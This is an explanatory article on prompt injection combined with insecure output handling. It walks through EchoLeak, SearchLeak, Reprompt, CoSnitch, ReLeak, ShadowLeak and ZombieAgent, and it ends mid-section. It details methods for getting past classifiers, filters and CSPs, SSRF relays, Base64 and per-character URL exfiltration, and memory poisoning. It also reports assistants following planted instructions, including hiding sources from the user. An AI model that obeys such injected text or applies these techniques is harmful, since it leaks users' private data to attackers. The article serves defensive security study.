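# Prompt injection combined with insecure output handling: why the pair recurs in serious LLM incidents

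## What prompt injection and insecure output handling are, and how they combine

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them even though neither the software's operator nor its user intended it to. Insecure output handling is a flaw in the rest of the software, where another component displays, runs or acts on the model's output without the checks its programmers would have applied to text from an untrusted source.

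Prompt injection and insecure output handling can each do harm alone, but the combination is worse. Injection lets an outsider influence what the model writes, and careless handling lets that text affect somebody's files, browser or money. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) explained in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that one incoming email could exploit EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to leak the recipient's private data.

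### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts what comes next. The developer of a product built on the model decides what goes into that sequence. For an email assistant, it might be a paragraph of standing instructions, then the user's question, then five messages found by searching the mailbox. The developer intends the instructions as orders and the messages as material to work on, but the software joins them end to end. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes everything as being "glued together into a sequence of tokens".

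Prompt injection came to light in September 2022, when Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, to translate a sentence from English into French. The sentence was an instruction to write a taunt instead of translating, and GPT-3 wrote the taunt. Goodside then warned GPT-3 in his request that the text might contain directions meant to trick it and that it must not follow them, but it wrote the taunt again. A day after Goodside posted his first examples, Willison (2022) named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and pointed out that it mattered outside the laboratory because developers were already selling products that pasted a customer's text onto the end of a prewritten prompt.

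Willison took the name from SQL injection, an attack on databases. A website may build a database command by pasting in text that a visitor typed, such as a username. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the username early and add a command of their own, which the database then runs. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. Willison hoped language models could likewise have one slot for instructions and another for data. Niel Thiart told him that one of the GPT-3 models already had two such slots, and that instructions placed in the data slot still worked. Goodside tried wrapping the untrusted sentence in quotation marks, as programmers do with data, but Brian Mastenbrook got round that with a sentence that imitated the end of the quotation. In April 2023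 Willison added a note to his post saying that separate slots now looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture.

Four days after coining the term "prompt injection", Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection and cross-site scripting (an attacker's script running in another person's browser as if it came from a trusted site), but not how to beat prompt injection reliably. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's project on language-model risks, told the security company ReversingLabs in 2026 that prompt injection had at first seemed like SQL injection, something careful programmers could largely avoid. He now regards it as unavoidable. He thinks the leading developers keep making their models harder to fool, but attackers improve faster. This is an experienced person's judgement, not a measurement,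 and researchers are still studying why models confuse instructions with data.

Some products use a model to read text that strangers write, such as email, web pages or support tickets. Anyone who can send the email, edit the page or open the ticket can therefore try to give the model instructions, without needing a password or stolen account. The attempt may fail, since models ignore many planted instructions and do not respond the same way every time. But the attacker can reword the message and send it again, usually at no cost.

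### Direct and indirect injection

In Goodside's examples, the person typing was also the attacker, which is called direct injection. An early public case followed within days, when a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet about remote work. Twitter users soon got it to issue threats against the president. The startup was embarrassed, but little else happened. Someone who injects text into their own session mostly gets what the application would have let them have anyway, unless the model has privileges that its users lack.

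In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is someone other than the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and worked out its consequences. The attacker plants instructions in material that someone else's model is likely to fetch. When the victim asks an ordinary question, the software retrieves the planted text along with other material, and the model acts on it with the victim's data and permissions. The paper classifies these attacks by how the text reaches the model. An attacker can leave it on a web page or in a code repository for a search to find, email it to a mailbox that a model processes, or trick a person into copying it from a website and pasting it into a chat.

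Greshake and colleagues tested prompt injection on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, which could read the page a user had open in Edge. They hid instructions in a part of a page's source that the browser does not display. Bing Chat followed them, and in most cases kept following them for the rest of the conversation. It ended the session when a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but did not block the same prompts when they came from a page. The researchers also tested a mock assistant they had built on GPT-4, which could read email, look up contacts and send messages. An incoming email made it forward that email to the address book, as a computer worm would.

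These demonstrations used systems from early 2023. The mock assistant ran on prepared content and had no connection to real accounts, and the attacks on GitHub Copilot's code suggestions were much less effective in larger programs. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed now. The paper's lasting contribution is to show how planted text can reach tools through a model, because models still mix data with instructions.

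People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to produce something its maker forbids, such as a recipe for napalm. Willison reserves the term prompt injection for attacks that depend on trusted and untrusted text sharing one context. He thinks the confusion does harm, because developers who mistake injection for jailbreaking tend to dismiss it as an embarrassment for the model vendor that doesn't concern them. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes security guidance) defines prompt injection more broadly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it includes any input, from a legitimate or malicious user, that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. The narrower, indirect kind matters most when output handling is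 also weak, because the attacker and the victim are then different people.

### Insecure output handling

OWASP named the second weakness, insecure output handling, in 2023, in the first edition of its Top 10 for language-model applications. The second entry on that list, *LLM02*, defines it as "insufficient validation, sanitization, and handling of the outputs" of a model before they reach other components. Validation means checking that a value is of the expected kind. Sanitisation means removing or neutralising the parts that another program would treat as commands. According to the entry, whoever controls the prompt can influence the output, so passing that output on unchecked amounts to "providing users indirect access to additional functionality".

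In security, a sink is the component that receives the model's output and gives it an effect. The 2023 entry has two common examples. An application may pass output straight into a system shell, which runs typed commands, and this lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine (remote code execution). Or the application may send JavaScript or Markdown (a light notation for headings, links and images) to the user's browser, which results in cross-site scripting. In the 2025 edition, the entry became OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*. The definition hardly changed, but the list of sinks grew to include database queries, file paths and email templates. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary of the current edition, adds both terminals that act on hidden control codes and display software that automatically fetches whatever an answer refers to.

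Both the 2023 and 2025 versions list indirect prompt injection as a condition that worsens the weakness because it could give an attacker privileged access to the victim's environment. Both also include a scenario that combines the two. A user asks a tool to summarise a web page, an instruction planted on the page leads the model to gather sensitive content from the conversation, and the model sends that content to the attacker's server without any checks or filtering.

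OWASP distinguishes insecure output handling from overreliance, in which people or organisations depend too much on a model's answers being accurate and appropriate. A manager who believes a false summary is over-relying on the model, even if the screen shows only plain text. Insecure output handling concerns what the next program does with the text, whether or not the text is true. An accurate summary is dangerous if it also contains a script that the browser will run. The 2025 entry still calls the other category "Overreliance", although the same edition renamed it "Misinformation".

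Excessive agency is the other related category, and it is harder to separate from insecure output handling. It means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), another vendor's guide, gives an example of each: a mail extension that can send messages when it only needs to read them, a read-only integration whose account can delete records, and a high-impact action that runs without anyone confirming it. Output handling concerns how the application checks output before acting on it, while excessive agency concerns how much the application could do in response to that output, whether or not it is checked. A careless design will usually have both faults, and one incident can reasonably be classified under either.

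The numbering has shifted with each edition, which makes older references confusing. Respan traces the entries as follows, and the numbers double as ranks.

| Weakness | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | LLM01 | LLM01 | LLM01 |
| Insecure, later improper, output handling | LLM02 | LLM05 | LLM10 |
| Excessive agency | LLM08 | LLM06 | LLM03 |
| Overreliance, later misinformation | LLM09 | LLM09 | LLM07 |

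Output handling has dropped to last place while its scope has widened. Advait Patel, who created an OWASP security tool, told ReversingLabs that the entries above it had become more urgent, but that output handling was still not safe. The rise of excessive agency is consistent with his explanation, since a growing share of model output now consists of actions.

### The path from text to effect

An attack that uses both weaknesses takes four steps.

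1. The attacker's text enters a place that the system reads, such as an inbox, a web page or a ticket queue.
2. The model reads that text together with its instructions and whatever else the software has supplied.
3. The model's output carries the attacker's intent, as a link, a piece of markup, program code or a request for an action.
4. A sink gives the output its effect.

Prompt injection covers the first step through the third, and insecure output handling is the failure at the handover from the third step to the fourth. Only the model's response is unpredictable. Email delivery is routine, and a browser given an image address will fetch the image every time. The attacker therefore needs the model to comply only once, because ordinary software reliably carries out the other steps.

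The path gets longer when the model is an agent, meaning that it calls tools over several steps to complete a task. A tool call is structured output, typically a function name and its arguments, that the surrounding software carries out. The software then feeds the result back to the model. If that result contains text from an outsider, it can carry a new injection into the next step. The self-forwarding email in Greshake and colleagues' tests extended the path to another model, because the message that one model sent was the injection that the other would read.

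### A helpdesk summariser, three times

Suppose a company has a language model read the overnight support tickets and write a digest, which staff open in a browser each morning. Customers' tickets include phone numbers, order details and sometimes passwords. In one ticket, an attacker asks the model to end the digest with an image whose web address contains the personal details from the other tickets.

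In the first version, the company displays the digest as plain text. The model follows the injected request and writes the image reference, but the staff see only a long, odd web address at the bottom of the page. No image is fetched, because the address is displayed as text. The attacker has still tampered with the digest. A subtler ticket might have made the model report that a manager had approved a refund, and a hurried employee might have paid it. But that attack has to get past a human reader, and it doesn't show the attacker other customers' data.

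The second version has the unsafe display but no injection. The staff page converts the model's Markdown into a formatted web page and loads any image that the digest mentions. A customer asks about a broken picture in an online shop and includes its address. The digest repeats the address, and the picture appears on the staff page. A tester should report this bug, but an outsider can do little with it. An attacker could put an image reference in a ticket, but summarising would probably remove it. Even if the reference survived, the attacker does not know the other customers' details and so cannot write them into the address.

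With both weaknesses present, the attacker no longer has to know the phone numbers, because the model can read every ticket and puts the numbers into the image address itself. When an employee opens the digest, the browser requests the image from the attacker's server, which logs the address and the phone numbers in it. The employee doesn't have to click anything. If the model ignores the ticket, the attacker can send a reworded one the next night. Of the three designs, only this one gives an outsider a dependable attack.

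### Malformed output and unauthorised actions

In the helpdesk example, the company could have stopped the leak by treating the digest only as text to display. Failing to do so is insecure output handling in the narrow sense. The output contained something the next program would interpret, and the application should have escaped it (rewritten the special characters so that they have no effect) or rejected it. Web developers have dealt with this class of bug for decades, and most of the advice in OWASP's entry comes from their practice.

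In a broad sense, insecure output handling also includes acting on well-formed output without checking whether the action should be taken. If the summariser has a tool for issuing refunds, a planted instruction could lead it to call that tool with a valid order number and a reasonable sum. Escaping would change nothing, and the call would pass a format check. The fault is that the application does not check whether anyone with the right to order a refund ordered this one. One of OWASP's own scenarios fits this broad sense. A user of a chat-based database tool asks for a query that deletes every table, and the application runs it. The query is correct SQL, so the fault lies in running it without scrutiny.

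In both such cases and insecure output handling in the narrow sense, a component took the model's output as sufficient reason to act, even though an outsider may have shaped that output. Classifying such cases separately as excessive agency would be neater, but it would hide this similarity. The documented incidents include both kinds.

### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025 Willison proposed a test for agents that requires no knowledge of any particular attack. It checks for three conditions, which he called the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data outside the system. He argued that an attacker can easily trick an agent that meets all three into fetching private data and sending it out.

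The third element, a way to send data out, is the easiest to overlook. The helpdesk company's staff page had one because loading an image sends a request to someone else's server, and a request can carry data. Nobody at the company had thought of the page as a way to send messages. A link can also carry data out if a user clicks it. According to Willison, vendors that receive reports of such leaks usually close the outgoing channel, which protects their own product. They cannot protect users who combine tools from different suppliers. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models, encourages users to do this. One tool reads private files, another reads the public web, and a third can send a request, though each may be harmless alone. Sometimes a single tool has all three abilities. GitHub's official server for the protocol could read public issues, read private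 code and publish changes.

According to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a training company's guide, the 2026 OWASP edition cites the trifecta as a check to make before deployment, because removing any one of the three elements closes the high-impact route. This is true for data theft, as the plain-text version of the helpdesk shows, but not for other kinds of damage. An agent that can issue refunds can lose the company's money without private data or a hidden channel, as long as it reads text from an outsider and has a tool that acts on the model's output.

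## Microsoft 365 Copilot: replies that load images and leak email

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It answers employees' questions about their work using their email, files and chats. Since January 2025, security researchers have found several ways for an outsider to extract that material. In two of the best-documented cases, EchoLeak and SearchLeak, Copilot wrote a reply containing an image, and the employee's browser leaked the data by loading the image, as in the helpdesk example.

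### How an image leaks text

A browser requests each image on a page from the image's address, and whoever writes that address can add any text after the server's name. The server's owner can read that text in its log, even if the server has no such image.

Willison uses the term "Markdown exfiltration" for attacks that get a chat assistant to display a Markdown image that leaks data in this way. Exfiltration means moving private data to a place the attacker can read. When the AI security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak in June 2025, Willison described it as an extended variant of leaks he had already seen in a dozen products.

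Websites can reduce the risk with a content security policy (CSP), a set of rules that the site sends with the page. The rules include an allowlist of domains from which the browser may load images. If the attacker's server is not on the list, the browser does not make the request. But the policy governs only the browser, so if an allowed server fetches any address a visitor gives it, the policy does not stop that server from contacting the attacker.

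### EchoLeak: an email from a stranger

Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot worked internally before they found EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). One of them, Ravia (2025), gives the fullest account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. A zero-click attack requires nothing from the victim beyond normal use of the product.

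When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, stored files and Teams chats for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. Only people inside the organisation can question Copilot, but anyone can send an employee an email that Copilot may later retrieve.

The attacker must first get Copilot to retrieve the email. Such search systems often convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then pick the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. An email on a single subject would come up only for questions on that subject, so the researchers wrote one long email with many sections. They presented each section as a guide to a different office matter, such as onboarding, leave or common HR questions, and put the same instructions in each. They didn't know exactly how Copilot's search worked, because Microsoft doesn't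 publish the details. Ravia writes that Copilot retrieved the email when they asked about various topics, but he gives no success rate.

Accounts of the attack differ on when Copilot reads the email. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes Copilot as scanning the mailbox in the background. In Ravia's more technical account, the email enters the prompt when the employee asks a question that matches it. In that version, the victim has to use Copilot but doesn't have to open the email or click on anything.

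Microsoft had several safeguards between the incoming email and a leak.

**The injection classifier.** Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection a cross-prompt injection attack, or XPIA. It used a classifier, a program trained to recognise such attacks, to keep them from reaching the model. The researchers evaded it by addressing their instructions to the human recipient without mentioning Copilot or AI. Office email often asks people to find, collect and send things, so the message looked normal. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic training examples. More examples might help, but a request that is harmless when a person reads it can still be harmful when a model does.

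Once in the prompt, the instructions told the model to put the most sensitive information available in a web address. The attacker did not need to know what that information was. It could come from documents Copilot had retrieved for the employee's question, from earlier in the conversation, or from details that Copilot loads at the start, such as names. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", because text from outside the organisation directed the use of data from inside it. The attack could leak only what was in the model's context at that moment, not the whole mailbox at once.

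Copilot removed links to outside websites from its replies. Its filter recognised Markdown's usual link format, in which the address directly follows the link's text, but missed the reference format, which puts a label in the sentence and the address on a separate line. The software that displayed the reply still turned these into working links, which gave the researchers an attack that needed one click. The filter also missed images in the reference format, so the researchers replaced the link with an image, which the browser requested automatically.

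At this point the page's content security policy blocked the image because the attacker's domain was not on its allowlist. The list had about thirty entries, mostly for Microsoft's own services, so the researchers looked for one that would fetch an outside address. They first found a SharePoint feature that did so, but the victim would have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. Then they found a Teams address that fetched content from any address supplied to it, with no invitation. The browser requested an image from Teams, which the policy allowed. That request contained the attacker's address with the stolen text attached, and Microsoft's server fetched that address. Making a trusted server fetch an address the attacker chose is called server-side request forgery (SSRF).

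Copilot normally cites the sources it uses for an answer, which might have led a suspicious employee to the email. The attacker therefore wrote in the email that its reader should not mention it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot followed the instruction. Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak* that the victim would at worst have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that Microsoft had tried to block such attacks at several points but failed "because AI is so unpredictable and the attack surface is so big". Unpredictability could explain why the classifier failed and why the source reference was missing, but not why the link filter and the CSP failed. The filter would have missed the reference format every time, and the Teams service fetched outside addresses by design. Both failures came from ordinary programming oversights of a kind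 that web developers know how to find and fix.

### Five months to a repair

Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Goldman, Microsoft tried a fix in April but found more problems related to the flaw in May. Gruss said five months was very long for such a repair. He attributed the delay partly to how new the flaw was, because it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Reddy and Gujral date the completed fix to May. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June, the day Aim made its findings public. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. As far as Ravia knew, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack before the fix.

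Microsoft told Goldman that it had dealt with the issue before it affected any customers, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed this. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk until recently, but that there was no evidence anyone had targeted them. An assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, included in the entry in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, also found no exploitation. Nobody has contradicted Microsoft's statement, but outsiders cannot easily check it because Microsoft runs the service and keeps its logs.

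Reddy and Gujral, of George Washington University, based their case study of EchoLeak on public documents. They did not discover the vulnerability, and they say they neither reproduced the attack nor ran any experiments. Their paper is useful for its step-by-step classification of the attack. They class the email as prompt injection, and both the Teams relay and the link that survived filtering as insecure output handling. The paper is less reliable on remedies. A table of defences marks some as having given full coverage "in our tests", although they ran none, so the table can only be read as their reasoning about what ought to work.

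The whole attack is harder to classify. Ravia prefers to call it an indirect prompt injection but acknowledges that it also fits other OWASP categories, including insecure output handling. The GCVE entry puts it under a general class of weakness that covers failure to neutralise special elements "in output used by a downstream component". Both descriptions are accurate, because the attack needed the email to make the model write the address, and the unsafe display and the relay to make that address harmful.

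### SearchLeak: instructions inside a link

In July 2025 Microsoft (2025) described its defences against indirect prompt injection. They included isolating untrusted input so that the model could distinguish it from instructions, detecting attacks, and "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods". Deterministic blocking uses fixed rules rather than a model's judgement. Such rules can be dependable, but they cover only methods that someone has thought of.

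*SearchLeak*, published by the data-security company Varonis on 15 June 2026, described another way to leak data from Copilot. The vulnerability (CVE-2026-42824) affected Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches an organisation's email, meetings and files. An attacker had to exploit three weaknesses in succession and get an employee to click one link.

The search page can take its query from the q parameter in the web address, so a link can open the page with a search already filled in. Copilot treated the parameter's contents as instructions as well as search terms, and followed them as soon as the page opened. Varonis calls this parameter-to-prompt injection. The attacker writes the instructions into the link and sends it by email, chat or any other channel. The Hacker News observed that ordinary phishing filters were unlikely to flag the link because it leads to a genuine Microsoft site.

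In SearchLeak, the injected text reached Copilot as the employee's prompt, although the employee had not written it, so the attack fits awkwardly into the usual division between direct and indirect injection. In EchoLeak, the instructions were in a retrieved email, which Microsoft could at least try to label as untrusted. Labelling retrieved documents would not have helped against SearchLeak, because the hostile text was not in a document.

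In Varonis's example, the instructions tell Copilot to find an email and put its title into the address of an image. Titles can be valuable because services often send login codes in them. A code may work for only a few minutes, but a script watching the attacker's server could use it in that time. Varonis also lists salary data, acquisition plans and meeting notes as at risk. Copilot could expose these because it can search whatever the signed-in employee can see, but the attack that Varonis describes step by step steals only an email title.

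#### The image loaded before the check

Microsoft had anticipated that a reply might contain dangerous HTML, and its safeguard wrapped the reply in a code block. Browsers display HTML in a code block as plain text, so an image tag there does not trigger a request.

The wrapping happened too late. Copilot streams its replies, so the page shows each part while the model is still writing the rest. Until the reply was complete, the page treated any HTML in it as real markup, and the browser requested the image as soon as the tag arrived. By the time Copilot finished writing and the safeguard converted the tag into harmless text, that request had already sent the data out. Anyone inspecting the finished page would have found the safeguard apparently working.

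This is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations happens first. A complete reply is easier to check than one that arrives in fragments, because a fragment may end halfway through a tag. But a browser acts on the fragments as they arrive. Varonis recommends sanitising output at the moment of display.

#### Bing as the relay

The page's CSP still blocked images from the attacker's domain, but it allowed images from Bing. Bing has a search-by-picture feature that fetches a picture from any address it is given. The image in Copilot's reply therefore pointed to Bing, with the attacker's address and the stolen title inside the request. When the browser contacted Bing, Bing contacted the attacker's server, which logged the title.

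Varonis calls the relay a classic SSRF. The same technique had worked through Teams a year earlier, and the allowlist that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing. Anyone reviewing that list after EchoLeak could have checked whether each service would fetch an address supplied by a stranger. Microsoft may have done so and missed this feature, or decided that Copilot needed images from Bing, but it has not said.

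Microsoft published its advisory on 4 June, eleven days before Varonis explained the attack. The advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates the flaw as critical, records no exploitation and says Microsoft had already fully mitigated it. As with EchoLeak, customers did not need to install anything.

### No click or one click

Unlike SearchLeak, EchoLeak needed no click, which made it worse in one respect. An attacker could email thousands of employees and wait, and a careful employee had no suspicious link to avoid. But the attacker could not choose when the leak happened or what subject it covered. It happened when an employee asked a question that retrieved the email, and it drew on whatever else was in the model's context then.

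SearchLeak required the employee to click a link, but it gave the attacker more control. The link contained instructions for what Copilot should search for, and the search began when the employee opened the page. An attacker who wanted a login code could request one from another service and send the link while the code was still valid.

The two attacks were much alike from the reply onwards. Each made Copilot write an image address containing private text, got it past a safeguard meant to make output harmless, and used a trusted Microsoft domain to pass the text on. EchoLeak used a Markdown format that the link filter overlooked, and SearchLeak used the interval before the HTML safeguard took effect. Varonis notes that SearchLeak needed all three of its weaknesses, so fixing any one would have stopped this particular attack. Without the injection, the attacker could not have put HTML in the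 reply. Displaying the reply safely from the start would have neutralised the HTML, and without a relay the CSP would have blocked the request.

### More repairs, more leaks

Varonis had already found a related flaw in Copilot Personal, the consumer version, which it described in *Reprompt* (2026). The victim again clicked a link with instructions in its q parameter, but this time Copilot itself fetched a web address containing the victim's details, rather than leaking them through an image. A safeguard removed sensitive text from such addresses, but only on the first request, so the researchers told Copilot to do everything twice. In their test, the safeguard removed a secret phrase from the first address but not the second. The attacker's server could then reply with further instructions, asking for more information each time. According to The Next Web, Varonis reported Reprompt in August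 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. The flaw did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot customers.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (August 2026) described further attacks on Copilot Personal. Copilot had mentioned an undocumented link parameter to the researchers while explaining why a link could not run a prompt automatically. The parameter did make this possible, and after one click Copilot could search the victim's connected accounts, such as Gmail, and send what it found by fetching a web address. In a separate attack, a web page planted lasting instructions in Copilot's memory of the user when Copilot summarised the page. Varonis had reported the flaws in December 2025, so the repair took about eight months.

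On 3 December 2026, the researchers who found EchoLeak disclosed three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which they collectively named ReLeak. By then they worked for Cato Networks, which had bought Aim in September 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes the attacks. Like EchoLeak, each began with an email and needed no click. One again put private text into an image address and had Bing fetch it. In another, Copilot created a document containing the attacker's address, which a Microsoft background service then visited. The third used Copilot's code interpreter, a supposedly isolated environment for running programs, to contact an outside server directly.

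| Attack | Product | What the victim did | How the data left | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asked an ordinary question | Image request through Teams | May 2025 |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | Clicked a link | Copilot fetched a web address | January 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Copilot Enterprise Search | Clicked a link | Image request through Bing | By June 2026 |
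| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | Clicked a link | Copilot fetched a web address | August 2026 |
| ReLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Made an ordinary request | Image request through Bing, a generated document, or the code interpreter | September to November 2026 |

Bing's second appearance is awkward for Microsoft, which had repaired SearchLeak by June. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company patched the ReLeak image route on 15 November. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) names Teams as its example of a service that could get round the browser's rules, so the press accounts disagree on the relay. If Infosecurity Magazine is right about Bing, the earlier repair either left Bing available as a relay or closed only one way of using it. In both accounts, a trusted service could still make a request that the browser could not.

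It was also still possible to get instructions into Copilot. In 2025 the researchers got past the classifier with an email that read like a request to its recipient. For ReLeak, Cato's researchers told how Copilot rejected a direct instruction but followed one presented as a routine business requirement, in a passage quoted by TechRadar. The rejection suggests that the defences stop crude attempts, but an attacker can keep rewording, and the researchers now had AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts.

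This record does not show that Copilot is less secure than its competitors. Its wide use makes it an obvious target for researchers, and Microsoft publishes advisories even for flaws it has already fixed on its own servers, so Copilot's flaws are more likely to become public than those of a less examined product. Varonis and Cato also sell security products, which gives them a reason to describe their findings dramatically. None of the five disclosures included evidence that criminals had used the attack.

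The safeguards did make the attack harder. EchoLeak's finders needed three months of study to get past a classifier, a link filter and a CSP. But Microsoft's repairs are limited because a product like Copilot has many ways to send a request, and new features add more. Blocking a Markdown format or a relay stops the attack that used it, while the model still reads strangers' text and has access to private data.

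A broader rule, that Copilot's page never loads images from addresses the model wrote, would have stopped both EchoLeak and SearchLeak. Neither the missed Markdown format nor the late HTML check would then have caused an automatic leak, and the allowlist would not have mattered. Users would have lost some pictures in their replies. The rule would not have stopped Reprompt or CoSnitch, because Copilot itself fetched the attacker's address in those attacks, and the browser didn't need to display anything.

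## ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with private accounts: leaks through ordinary tool calls

Other assistants besides Copilot can open web addresses themselves, and some can also write to a calendar or save a file. Each of these actions is a tool call, and any of them can put private data where an attacker can read it. Researchers have demonstrated leaks in which ChatGPT opened an address, Gemini created a calendar entry and Claude uploaded a file.

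### ShadowLeak: an email to the Deep Research agent

OpenAI launched Deep Research, a mode of ChatGPT, in February 2025. The user sets a topic, and the agent reads web pages and documents for five to thirty minutes, then writes a report. Users can also connect it to private accounts such as Gmail. An agent with access to the mailbox and the web meets all three conditions of the lethal trifecta.

*ShadowLeak*, published by the security company Radware, describes an attack that begins with an email disguised as a follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring. The email's instructions, which the sender can hide in tiny or white text, tell the Deep Research agent to find an employee's name and home address elsewhere in the inbox. The agent should then open a supposed staff lookup page on the attacker's server, adding the name and address to the end of the URL. When the user asks Deep Research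 to go through the day's email, the agent reads the planted message along with the rest and opens the page, which sends the details to the attacker.

Deep Research refused the early versions of the attack. It identified a plain request to send personal details to an outside address as malicious, and it also rejected an email claiming that the user had asked for the transfer. It treated the address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. The researchers then asked the agent about its capabilities, learned that it had a tool for opening addresses directly, and named that tool in the email, which worked some of the time. They added a request to retry after failures, which they blamed on network trouble, but the agent sometimes opened the address without attaching the data.

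Asking the agent to encode the details in Base64, supposedly to keep them secure, finally worked. Base64 is a standard way of rewriting data as letters and digits, and anyone can reverse it. Radware inferred from the agent's behaviour and the reasoning ChatGPT displayed that the model encoded the details before handing over the request, so the software that carried out the request received only what looked like a meaningless string. The researchers report that the final version succeeded in every repeated test, but don't say how many they ran.

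This leak was harder to stop than EchoLeak because the request came from OpenAI's servers, where neither the browser's content security policy nor an employer's web filter could detect it. Radware also found that OpenAI restricted the addresses from which ChatGPT could display images, but found no comparable limit on the addresses the agent could open. The attacker therefore did not need a trusted relay such as Teams or Bing.

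Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers and acknowledged it on 3 September. Radware made it public on 18 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*.

### ZombieAgent: one address for each character

OpenAI blocked ShadowLeak by stopping ChatGPT from altering addresses, according to the technology site CCStartup (2026). ChatGPT could still open an address exactly as it found it, but it would not add words or the user's data to one, even when instructed to.

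Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the company got round the rule. The attacker's email lists 37 addresses on the attacker's server that differ only in the last character, with one for each letter of the alphabet, one for each digit and one for a space. ChatGPT finds the private text, converts it to lower case and opens the addresses that spell it out, one character at a time. This doesn't break the rule because ChatGPT never alters an address.

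#### How much a choice can carry

Suppose the attacker wants a six-digit login code from the victim's inbox. If the code is 402917, ChatGPT opens the address ending in 4, then the one ending in 0, and so on. After six requests the attacker can read the code from the server's log.

Information theory measures such a message in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A choice among N addresses can carry at most log₂ N bits, so each request in this scheme can carry

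log₂ 37 ≈ 5.2 bits.

A six-digit code has a million possible values, or about 19.9 bits (log₂ 1,000,000). Six requests could carry about 31 bits, but some of that capacity is unused because 27 of the 37 addresses stand for characters that never occur in a number. A more efficient scheme would need only four requests, since four choices among 37 allow 1,874,161 combinations and three allow only 50,653. But the model would have to convert the code into another number system without a mistake, and spelling it out is simpler. The attacker could also supply a thousand addresses, one for every group of three digits, so that two requests would be enough.

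OpenAI's rule controlled what an address could contain, but ZombieAgent's addresses contain nothing private. The attacker writes all 37 before knowing anything about the victim, and the data leaks through which ones ChatGPT opens and in what order. Software that compares each address with the original will therefore always find a match. Even a single fixed address can leak something. If ChatGPT opens it only when the inbox mentions a takeover, the attacker learns whether the inbox mentions one. As long as private data can influence which addresses ChatGPT opens, banning altered addresses limits how fast the data leaks but doesn't stop it.

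The limit still helps. ShadowLeak sent a full name and home address in one request, but a forty-character address now takes forty requests, and a monitor could notice a burst of nearly identical ones. The attacker also has to keep the characters in order. Radware did this by preparing a separate set of URLs for each position in the text, so that one URL stands for "7 in the fourth place" and the attacker can sort the log afterwards. A six-digit code needs sixty URLs, ten for each position.

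#### Memory and spread

Radware also found a way to make the leak persist across chats. ChatGPT keeps a memory, a set of notes about the user that it consults in later chats. OpenAI had imposed two restrictions to prevent this kind of leak. Once ChatGPT had used a connected account, it could not use memory in the same chat, and it could not open an attacker's address stored in memory. But it could still use memory first and a connected account afterwards.

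To exploit this, the attacker needs the victim to share one doctored file with ChatGPT. Instructions in the file make ChatGPT save a note to read a particular email from the attacker, and follow the instructions in it, whenever the user sends a message. The addresses stay in the email, outside the memory that OpenAI had restricted. Another note makes ChatGPT save any sensitive information the user mentions. In a separate demonstration, the researchers changed a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice, a kind of damage that requires no outgoing channel.

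The attack could also spread. ChatGPT leaked the email addresses it found in the inbox, and the attacker's server then sent the same malicious message to each of them. ZombieAgent therefore needs only permission to read email, whereas in Greshake and colleagues' 2023 test the assistant forwarded the message itself and so needed permission to send email.

#### OpenAI's repair

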